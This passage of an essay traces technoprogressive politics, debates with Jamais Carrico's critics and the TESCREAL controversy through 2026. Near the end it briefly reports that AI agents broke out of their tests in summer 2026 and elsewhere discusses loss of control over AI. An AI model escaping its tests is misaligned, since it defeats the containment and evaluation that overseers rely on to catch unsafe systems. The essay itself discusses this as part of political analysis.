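Technoprogressives can argue that the success of AI strengthens their case. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), published on his blog dw2, the futurist David Wood accepts that AI could provide more than enough for everyone. But he thinks the few people who will control the most advanced systems are a catastrophic risk in their own right, and deserve as much attention as the danger of an AI nobody controls. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about uncontrolled AI, writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that even if superintelligence did not endanger humanity's survival, it would threaten "the power of everyone not developing it".

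The argument for settling distribution early has four steps.

1. As machines do more of the work, more income goes to the people who own them.
2. People whose work nobody needs can no longer bargain by withholding it.
3. The owners can spend part of their wealth on resisting later attempts to tax it.
4. So most people can secure a share more easily now than after the change is complete.

This goes further than Carrico, who wanted a basic income at once but did not say that the chance to win one might pass. The third step is the least certain. Rich owners have often failed to stop popular taxes, and a government might find it easier to tax a few enormous companies than millions of small ones. But a country that waits risks finding out too late that its voters no longer have enough influence.

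The argument also assumes that the machines obey their owners. If they do not, dividing the shares fairly will protect nobody, and preventing the loss of control has to come first. Governments can work on both problems, sometimes with the same measure. For example, inspectors who can see what a company is building could warn about both an unsafe system and a dangerous concentration of power.

### Were the early planners right?

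The opposing argument is that AI's success vindicates the people who began to plan for superintelligence when almost everyone laughed at them. In 2007 Nick Tarleton told Carrico that the urgency of the matter was largely a technical question. He reasoned that if superintelligence had even a modest chance of arriving within a few decades and would transform the world, it deserved far more than the "nearly zero" effort it was getting. His conclusion follows from those two conditions, and the record since then supports the first. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that participants at that year's summit were discussing dates of 2030, or 2050 at the latest, which no longer look foolish.

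The early planners deserve most credit for noticing the problem. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whether the Singularity Institute had produced any papers or tools that would help make AI friendly. Tallinn said his knowledge of its research was limited, but he thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem, since the AI developers he talked to were not always aware of it (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

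Their plans turned out worse than their warnings. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making the AI of "a random AGI project 30 years from now" safe by showing the project a set of results. He thought a project would need to have taken great care over safety "from the ground up". Powerful systems arrived much sooner than in his example. The companies that built them employed safety researchers, but by his standards no company was nearly careful enough.

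In 2007 the commenter Utilitarian made a more modest proposal to Carrico. Utilitarian suggested that published research on the implications of AI could make later corporate or military projects more likely to take safety into account, and that donors might pay for university posts in machine ethics. This didn't require a secret laboratory or a heroic team of programmers, and Carrico could have supported it without giving up any of his politics. The proposal is also closer than anything in the institute's early plans to the work that has since done some good.

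Being right about the danger did not entitle the planners to decide how to respond to it. The anonymous commenter of September 2007 had also asked when it would have been best to begin public discussion of nuclear weapons. Jfehlinger suggested 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about a possible bomb, because physicists knew by then that one was feasible. That was too late for the public to have much influence. The United States used the bomb six years later, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968. The letter was also private. It helped to start the American bomb programme, and Einstein later said that he would not have signed it if he had known that the fear of a German bomb was unjustified.

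## Disagreement among technoprogressives and the critique's later relatives

Carrico and Hughes agreed about basic income, public healthcare and much of what was wrong with the Singularity movement. They defended a basic income on the same conference panel in 2005, but by 2009 they were arguing in public about whether a progressive could work inside transhumanism. Hughes thought progressives could win the movement over, while Carrico thought anyone who joined it had already accepted its main mistake.

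### Hughes's case for joining

Hughes made his case in 2009 in a short history of transhumanist politics, and has added to it since. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People need both technical progress and democracy to be free, as some Enlightenment thinkers understood.
2. Automation can release people from drudgery, but without collective action it will impoverish them.
3. "Bourgeois" futurists deny this, and expect technology or free markets to end scarcity without any public policy.
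4. If progressives stay away, these futurists will be the only people offering a hopeful account of new technology.
5. So progressives should join the movement, argue with the libertarians in it and take its best ideas into ordinary politics.

Hughes believed this was already happening. He wrote that many academics moved towards transhumanism in response to calls for strong regulation of enhancement from President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. He named the bioethicists John Harris, Julian Savulescu and Arthur Caplan, who defended enhancement but refused to call themselves transhumanists. He also thought the anti-government right was losing influence as more transhumanists took an interest in regulation and security.

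The bioethicists are an awkward example, because they brought these ideas into mainstream debate without joining the movement.

### Carrico's case against it

Carrico replied that nobody can have a politics of technology in general. A green, a libertarian and a social democrat disagree about which inventions are worth having, who should own them and what they are for. A movement that welcomes all three, as Hughes's "big tent" did, can hold together only by treating those disagreements as secondary. Carrico thought this suited people who already had power. He called Hughes a well-meaning man of the democratic left, but thought Hughes was lending respectability to a movement that worked against his own aims.

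People with different politics do cooperate. Socialists and conservatives can campaign together for more dementia research while disagreeing about taxes. Carrico's objection is weak against an alliance with such a specific aim, but much stronger against one that claims to have a vision of the whole human future.

Carrico also accused Hughes of misdescribing the movement's membership. Hughes had presented basic income as a transhumanist cause and the Singularity as the preoccupation of a subculture. Carrico thought that only a tiny minority of transhumanists wanted a basic income and that most believed in some version of the Singularity. He gave no figures, but the Extropian poll of 2002 lends his claim some support.

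Hughes later gave better evidence against his optimism. He had reported in 2009 that the right was in decline, but his 2012 history for *Zygon* described how libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association and had pushed out the left. He thought they had since come to dominate the movement with the help of Peter Thiel's money.

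The two men were closer on regulation. One of Carrico's readers accused Hughes of a "nascent left-wing authoritarianism" for wanting to police artificial minds that might never exist. Carrico answered that accountable governments may reasonably regulate software that distributes costs and risks unfairly, but that talk of machine overlords only inflamed the discussion. He was more worried that Hughes would impose his idea of an "optimal" body in the name of healthcare. Hughes had described some disability-rights groups as radical opponents of enhancement. Carrico thought disabled people could reasonably value lives that Hughes considered less than optimal.

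In 2015 Carrico extended his criticism to the whole camp. He wrote that he had "found technoprogressives to be untrustworthy progressives", and added that he had popularised the label himself. He accused them of allying with reactionaries too readily and of excusing inequality by promising that progress would eventually deal with it. The board fight gives the first charge some support, but the second does not fit Hughes, who had been demanding since 2007 that everybody receive a share of what robots produce.

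### The Technoprogressive Declaration

After losing the board, the left wing organised separately. Hughes (2014) published the *Technoprogressive Declaration*, which a small caucus had drafted at a conference in Paris that November. The drafters were Hughes, David Wood of London Futurists, Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism and members of the French Transhumanist Association.

Their core commitment was that "both technological progress and democracy are required" for human emancipation. They called for:

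- a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education for everyone
- much more public research on ageing, with universal access to the resulting treatments
- faster approval of drugs and medical devices
- rights for all persons, "human or not"
- international cooperation to reduce existential risks

They also wanted alliances with existing movements, including those for workers, reproductive rights, drug-law reform and sexual minorities. This answers part of Carrico's complaint, because a libertarian could not agree to most of the document. The drafters also wrote that technology could make the world "dramatically better or worse", so they did not assume it would turn out well by itself.

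Other parts of the declaration would have confirmed his doubts. It stated that there is no distinction between therapy and enhancement, and offered the disability movement "assistive and curative technologies". A deaf person who does not regard deafness as an illness may want assistive technologies but resent the offer of curative ones. The declaration based its case for a guaranteed income on the claim that machines were destroying more jobs than they created, which American employment figures had not supported. It also did not mention war or climate change by name, though both would fall under its general references to catastrophic risk.

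Giulio Prisco defended transhumanists against the charge of determinism the following year, in his reply to Richard Jones. He wrote that he and transhumanists like him make plans, and that the future they want "isn't a predetermined outcome fixed in stone, it's a project". He also saw value in wishful thinking when it accompanies action, as when it keeps a swimmer going toward a distant shore.

This is a fair answer to Jones, but it would not have satisfied Carrico. He objected to one group choosing the destination, and that objection applies to a project as much as to a prophecy.

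### TESCREAL and other relatives

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres began making a broader case against the same movement, and the journal *First Monday* published it in April 2024. They argued that seven ideologies belong together and explain why companies are racing to build AGI. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

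Cosmists want humanity and its mechanical descendants to spread through the universe. Rationalists belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to look for ways to do the most good. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

The science journalist Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), and the media scholar Alexander Thomas covered much of the same ground. Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* divides politics into an "up wing", which trusts technology to remove every human limit, and a "down wing", which accepts limits. The table compares these critics with Carrico.

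| Critic | Main target | Central objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrico | Talk that turns practical aims into promises of transcendence | It hides political conflicts over particular technologies | Public funding, regulation and fair sharing of those technologies |
| Gebru and Torres | Seven ideologies behind the race to AGI | They carry on the attitudes of eugenics and concentrate power | AI systems with defined purposes that engineers can test |
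| Becker | Silicon Valley's plans for AI, immortality and space | They rest on bad science and serve billionaires | Heavy taxes on the largest fortunes |
| Thomas | Up-wing politics | It treats technology as an escape from politics and nature | A politics that accepts limits and mutual dependence |

Carrico has most in common with Gebru and Torres. He asked believers to define intelligence, and they argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system whose purpose is undefined. An engineer can test software that finds cracks in bridges on bridges with known cracks, but no list of tests covers a machine that is supposed to do any task. They also share his view that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise have the same picture of the future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, adds that companies use the language of safety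 to evade accountability, a charge close to Carrico's about prestige.

The critiques rely on different kinds of evidence. Carrico read texts closely for a way of talking that he also found in advertising and World Bank reports. Gebru and Torres trace people, institutions and money, and follow the movement's values back to early twentieth-century eugenics. The historical link is real, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But ancestry is no better as proof here than in the argument about religion. Carrico had also called transhumanism eugenic, but because of what transhumanists wanted to do, which is easier to check than where their ideas came from.

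### Whether Carrico influenced the later critics

The later critiques clearly resemble Carrico's, but there is no documented influence. Torres at least had an opportunity to be influenced, having once been an affiliate scholar at the IEET, which had republished Carrico's outline of the Superlative. In *TESCREAL*, Torres also dates the movement from the early 1990s, when the Extropians were organising. But Torres had plenty of other reasons to change sides, including years as a longtermist. DAIR presents the thesis without mentioning Carrico. Thomas cites Gebru, Torres and Hughes but not Carrico, even though he makes several of the same arguments.

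Other recent critics have arrived at similar ideas. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) groups transhumanism with strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. He acknowledges that researchers on existential risk disagree with one another. Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult* (2026) objects that people now treat cult-like beliefs about AI as settled fact, including the belief that society can only adapt to it. She wrote after SpaceX sold shares to the public partly on the promise of AGI or superintelligence, which she describes as "omniscient and omnipotent beings". Omniscience and omnipotence are two of Carrico's three divine attributes, but an AI could be superintelligent without having either.

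### The case against the acronym

Hughes and the computational neuroscientist Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, before the journal article appeared. They called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumped together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. They were still making the argument in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*, where they discussed what was wrong with the acronym and what could replace "bourgeois futurism".

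"Conspiracy theory" is too strong. Gebru and Torres mostly describe friendships, donations and published beliefs, and several of the ties are well documented, such as the summit at which DeepMind's founders met Thiel. The complaint about lumping is stronger, because Hughes had spent twenty years arguing with libertarian transhumanists and the acronym groups him with them. Carrico could have replied that Hughes had already associated himself with them by sharing organisations.

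*Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, published a more careful criticism, Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that insiders no longer notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths, but both believe that AI will largely determine humanity's future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, since a medieval peasant would think the two parties agree about nearly everything.

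Brennan objects that Torres infers a shared creed from shared assumptions. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to enhance anyone, and many who worry about it also buy malaria nets. The LessWrong administrator Oliver Habryka made the same point by saying he had never met a cosmist. Ben Goertzel published a manifesto for cosmists in 2010, but they are too few to explain much about the AI industry.

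Brennan also argues that the disagreement over priorities is mostly about facts. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction from climate change at one in a thousand. Brennan points out that a longtermist who knew of no greater danger would have to consider banning air travel, because so many future lives would be at stake. Longtermists do not campaign for a ban because they think AI is more dangerous. If so, someone who wants them to work on the climate should argue with them about AI rather than about the value of future people.

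This is a good reply to the claim that longtermism itself makes people neglect the present, and it fits the record of the forecasts. Brennan's suggestion that the movement has done nothing extreme, only what any campaign does, is less convincing, because its members helped found companies that are building what many of them consider the most dangerous technology in history.

Brennan's last criticism identifies a real difference between Torres and Carrico. Torres has written that people may need to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to the age of 15, and that premature babies depend on machines. Carrico, who also wanted scientific advance, would have agreed with Brennan on this point. But an objection to Torres's remedy does not refute the diagnosis, and Gebru and Torres's joint paper proposes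 a much milder remedy.

### Becker and Thomas

Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, relies on science more than the other critics do. He argues that the belief in salvation through technology appeals to billionaires because it reduces social problems to technical ones, promises endless growth for their companies and offers an escape from every limit, including death. He points out that Mars has toxic soil and no protection from radiation, and that moving into space only postpones the limits to growth. Arithmetic supports this last point, since if energy use kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years.

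These arguments are as strong as they were when he published them. His doubts about superintelligence have held up much less well, for the same reasons as Carrico's. Becker also has to explain why bad science attracts so much money. His answer is that it flatters the people who have the money, and this answer needs the kind of political analysis Carrico supplied.

Thomas takes his terms from the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who changed his name to FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. In 1973 FM-2030 declared that left and right were both "down", because both accepted that people would always face some limits. Thomas argues that this attempt to rise above politics has ended up serving the far right. He finds three habits of thought in its present form: ranking people by intelligence (hierarchy), promising the rich an escape to a private city, a bunker or another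 planet (exit), and making present suffering look small beside an immense future (scale).

To illustrate the scale, Thomas cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity loses 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives for every second it delays colonising the nearby galaxies. Thomas concludes that on this reasoning only people with technical expertise would matter much. Bostrom concluded instead that reducing the risk of extinction even slightly is worth far more than colonising them sooner. This favours caution, but it still allows enormous imagined numbers to outweigh people alive now, as Carrico's Professor Zed did.

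Thomas recognises Hughes's wing as a social-democratic exception to transhumanism's usual politics. He also admits that down-wing thinkers are better at describing the world than at inspiring people to change it. In the end he rejects his own two poles, arguing that the future "is not a choice between techno-scientific progress and technological relinquishment". In 2004, Carrico had made much the same point about transhumanists and luddites.

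### The organised technoprogressives in 2025 and 2026

Hughes and his institute, IEET, have become much more hostile to the technology industry, and it would now be hard to accuse him of making common cause with reactionaries. IEET started a newsletter called the Technoprogressive Hub in May 2025, and a month later published an article on the "creeping entanglement" of AI and fascism. In September 2026 Hughes told a conference in London that Thiel, Andreessen and Elon Musk had produced a new kind of authoritarianism. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) calls it "technofascism" and describes the European model of civil liberties and checks on corporations as the one to update.

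He argues that scientific knowledge comes from centuries of collective work, so its benefits belong to the public. This is a good argument against letting owners keep all the benefits, but it leaves open how much they should keep. He also criticises the left for falling into a "Luddite trap" by offering working people lower consumption while billionaires promise them energy and long lives. Carrico had objected to this kind of language in 2009, because environmentalists Hughes called technophobes often wanted different technology rather than less of it.

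Hughes (2026), in *IEET News*, summarises the current programme as fighting technofascism, making AGI a public utility, providing a universal basic income, extending healthy lives and securing control over one's own body. In its May 2026 newsletter, IEET (2026) mentioned "universal basic compute", which would give each person an allowance of computing power. The institute recommended an essay arguing that the left should democratise AI instead of fighting data centres, and suggested turning that fight into a demand for green energy.

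The utility proposal would share the benefits of AGI more fairly, but it assumes that somebody will build AGI. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban many systems that Hughes wants the public to own. Public ownership would not make these systems controllable, and giving everyone access to them could increase the danger.

The institute does take existential risk from AI seriously. Hughes lists it among the main threats of the time, and he and a colleague discussed the AI agents that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026. The programme for London Futurists' conference, *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, included a speaker from PauseAI UK, which wants AI development paused, along with the left-wing writer Paul Mason and Aubrey de Grey, who devised the SENS programme on ageing. The range of opinion was wide, but the movement is very small, and about 140 people came. The institute also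 counts some policies from better-known politicians, such as Congressman Ro Khanna, as technoprogressive. Like the bioethicists of 2009, these politicians did not have to become transhumanists for their views to be counted.

It is less clear whether the organised technoprogressives have given up the idea that technology is a single thing that advances by itself. Hughes told the conference that technological change is "not an autonomous force of nature", but in the same speech he said that technology was accelerating exponentially and that democracy would lose if it stood still. The May newsletter describes governing algorithms as a matter of "political power, not technological destiny", but only after dismissing the question of whether algorithms will govern at all. In October the institute recommended an essay by one of its scholars on why machines will "inevitably" replace most human labour.

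The institute's new work on war is also more cautious than Carrico's programme. It has begun a two-year project on autonomous weapons with the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, and its researchers include an American air force officer. The project's first paper is about the use of these weapons in Ukraine. People with military experience can correct mistakes outsiders would make about how armies use these systems, but they may also be slower to ask whether an army should have them.

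David Wood, who sits on the institute's board, has come closest to Carrico's position. In July 2026 he published a list of principles on his blog, dw2, in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*. He wrote that technological development is not an end in itself, and that people should first ask what purpose a technology serves and whose interests it advances. He also wrote that no single idea of a good life should bind everyone, and that nobody should lock later generations into arrangements they cannot escape. Carrico had argued for most of this in 2013 as a reason to stay out of the movement, whereas Wood offers it as a checklist for people inside and outside it. He warns them to expect resistance from anyone whose power the principles would limit.
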